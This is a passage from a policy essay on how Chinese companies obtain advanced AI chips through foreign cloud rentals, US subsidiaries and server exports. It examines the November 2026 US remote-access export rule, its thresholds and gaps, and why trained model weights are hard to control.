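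The Shanghai start-up INF Tech rented access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips operated by a company in Jakarta, Indonesia. Nvidia could not sell these chips to China, but lawyers considered the rental completely legal, according to Tom's Hardware.

Renting may provide at least as much computing power as smuggling. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is a limit on what they could rent, which King calculated by starting with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had bought since 2022. Subtracting sales to China and to firms that don't provide cloud services left 16 million, and subtracting the chips that leading American AI developers use left 11 million. Further deductions left about 9 million for rent.

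King based the lower figure on press reports of actual rentals and thinks the truth is probably close to it. A ChinaTalk simulation gave about 1 million, enough to increase China's computing power by at least 80 per cent. The lower figure almost equals Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, though both are very uncertain. If they are roughly right, Chinese developers would still have had a comparable supply through the cloud even if every smuggled chip had been stopped.

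### Chinese-owned buyers in the United States

Some Chinese companies buy American chips through subsidiaries in the United States, where the purchase is not an export. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified at least two such customers in November. One is RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose whose parent is the Chinese firm Yuxing InfoTech, according to Faisal's *CBS Investigation* (2026). Nvidia counts sales to RiCloud as domestic and lists it as a preferred partner, which gives it priority access to chips and technical support. RiCloud's chief executive graduated from a Chinese military university. The other company changed its name after the US government blacklisted its parent, according to ChinaTechNews.com's summary of the investigation (2026).

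Chinese ownership does not prove that the chips leave California or that a Chinese developer uses them. A data centre in San Jose is much easier for American officials to search than one in Shenzhen. CBS also found onward sales and leases to Southeast Asia, which are the bigger concern.

The server maker Aivres shows how large this trade can be. Asia Times describes it as the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List, although Aivres itself is not listed. The New York Times found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including more than $3 billion of Blackwell computers. Chinese customers such as ByteDance and Alibaba ultimately used the servers. Aivres also supplied the chips that INF Tech rented in Jakarta. These exports were worth more than twice the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case,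 but an estimate of smuggling could exclude all of them.

Nvidia also has close partners abroad that have Chinese state owners. CBS News' *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (2026) found that one of Nvidia's main partners in Southeast Asia works with four blacklisted Chinese entities.

These arrangements make it harder to compare countries. Epoch AI's customs data suggest that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips, but a server that ByteDance rents in Malaysia counts towards Malaysia's share.

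### The remote-access rule

For years, American export law did not treat renting out a computer as exporting it. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from a Washington law firm, traces this position to a BIS opinion of January 2009, which the agency repeated in 2014. A Malaysian data centre could therefore lawfully rent a Chinese customer access to chips that the customer could not buy.

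Since 19 November 2026, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips has needed a licence if they know a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies or others covered by the headquarters rule. The threshold equals about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each, but only about 330 of the newer B200s. INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Jakarta would provide about seven times the threshold.

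The rule adds up computing power across linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources, balance their work and copy data as a single system. Suppose an operator provides a Chinese company with 300 H100s at each of three sites. Each site provides about 4.7 million TPP, which is below the threshold. Together they provide 14.2 million, so the operator needs a licence if the sites are linked, but not otherwise. A customer might also rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated providers, much as Khan's buyers split their orders between factories. Training one model across different companies' sites would be slow and awkward, but the customer could easily use them for many smaller jobs.

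A data centre cannot avoid the rule by buying chips for permitted customers and later renting them to Chinese ones. According to Morrison Foerster, such a change of use can require a licence even if the current holder took no part in the original export. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue without risking future export restrictions.

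This deadline has prompted a legal objection. Morrison Foerster consider BIS's claims in the rule about the status of earlier rentals contestable. Data-centre operators can reasonably complain if officials now treat them as offenders for relying on an opinion that BIS had stood by since 2009. Applying a new requirement to future services is easier to defend, though an operator may still have to break a long contract.

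Some critics object to how the administration made the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The Treasury and National Security Council may have had good reasons to take over, but BIS staff must now answer companies' questions about definitions that others drafted.

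The exemption for recommendation systems may cause more trouble. It spares an ordinary commercial use by letting online shops and social media companies rent chips above the threshold to choose which products or videos to show people. But the same chips can train a language model at night. An inspector who sees only the number of chips and the electricity bill could not tell recommendation work from training. The data centre would need to monitor its customers' work more closely, which honest customers may dislike.

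Officials also depend on data centres to find out who is renting their chips. ChinaTalk argues for a "know your customer" scheme like those at banks, because otherwise the US government cannot learn how Chinese companies use rented chips. Without one, a customer could rent through a local front company, and the exporter might truthfully say it knew of no Chinese user. The threat of losing future chips also does little to deter a data centre that already has all it needs.

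The rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so it does not seem to reach a Chinese customer who rents chips in California. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing controls. If it closed that route and left the American one open, the work would at least come under American jurisdiction, where officials could subpoena records or cut off a customer, though the customer could still take home a finished model.

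### Designs and trained models

Khan's most valuable goods were designs, which were also the easiest to move. His centrifuge blueprints saved Pakistan's engineers years of work, and he could later sell copies without giving up the originals. Customs officers could have searched every container bound for Libya and still missed the weapon drawings, which a courier could carry in a bag or on a disk.

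Libya's experience suggests that intercepting parts was still worthwhile after the designs had leaked, because a country with blueprints must also obtain the machines and materials to use them. Libya had drawings of a bomb but no means of making the uranium for it.

A trained AI model is harder to contain in this way because it is a finished product. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, is 2 terabytes and fits on a single portable drive. The engineers who flew to Malaysia needed only thousands of dollars' worth of hardware to carry their data. Their company would need chips in China to run the model, but running one copy takes far fewer chips than training it.

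The abandoned worldwide licensing scheme included a control-list entry for the weights (numerical settings) of some models, but the November 2026 rule formally removed that entry. Officials can now refuse a licence for chips that would train a Chinese company's model in Malaysia. Once the model has been trained, they have little chance of stopping someone from carrying its weights through the airport.
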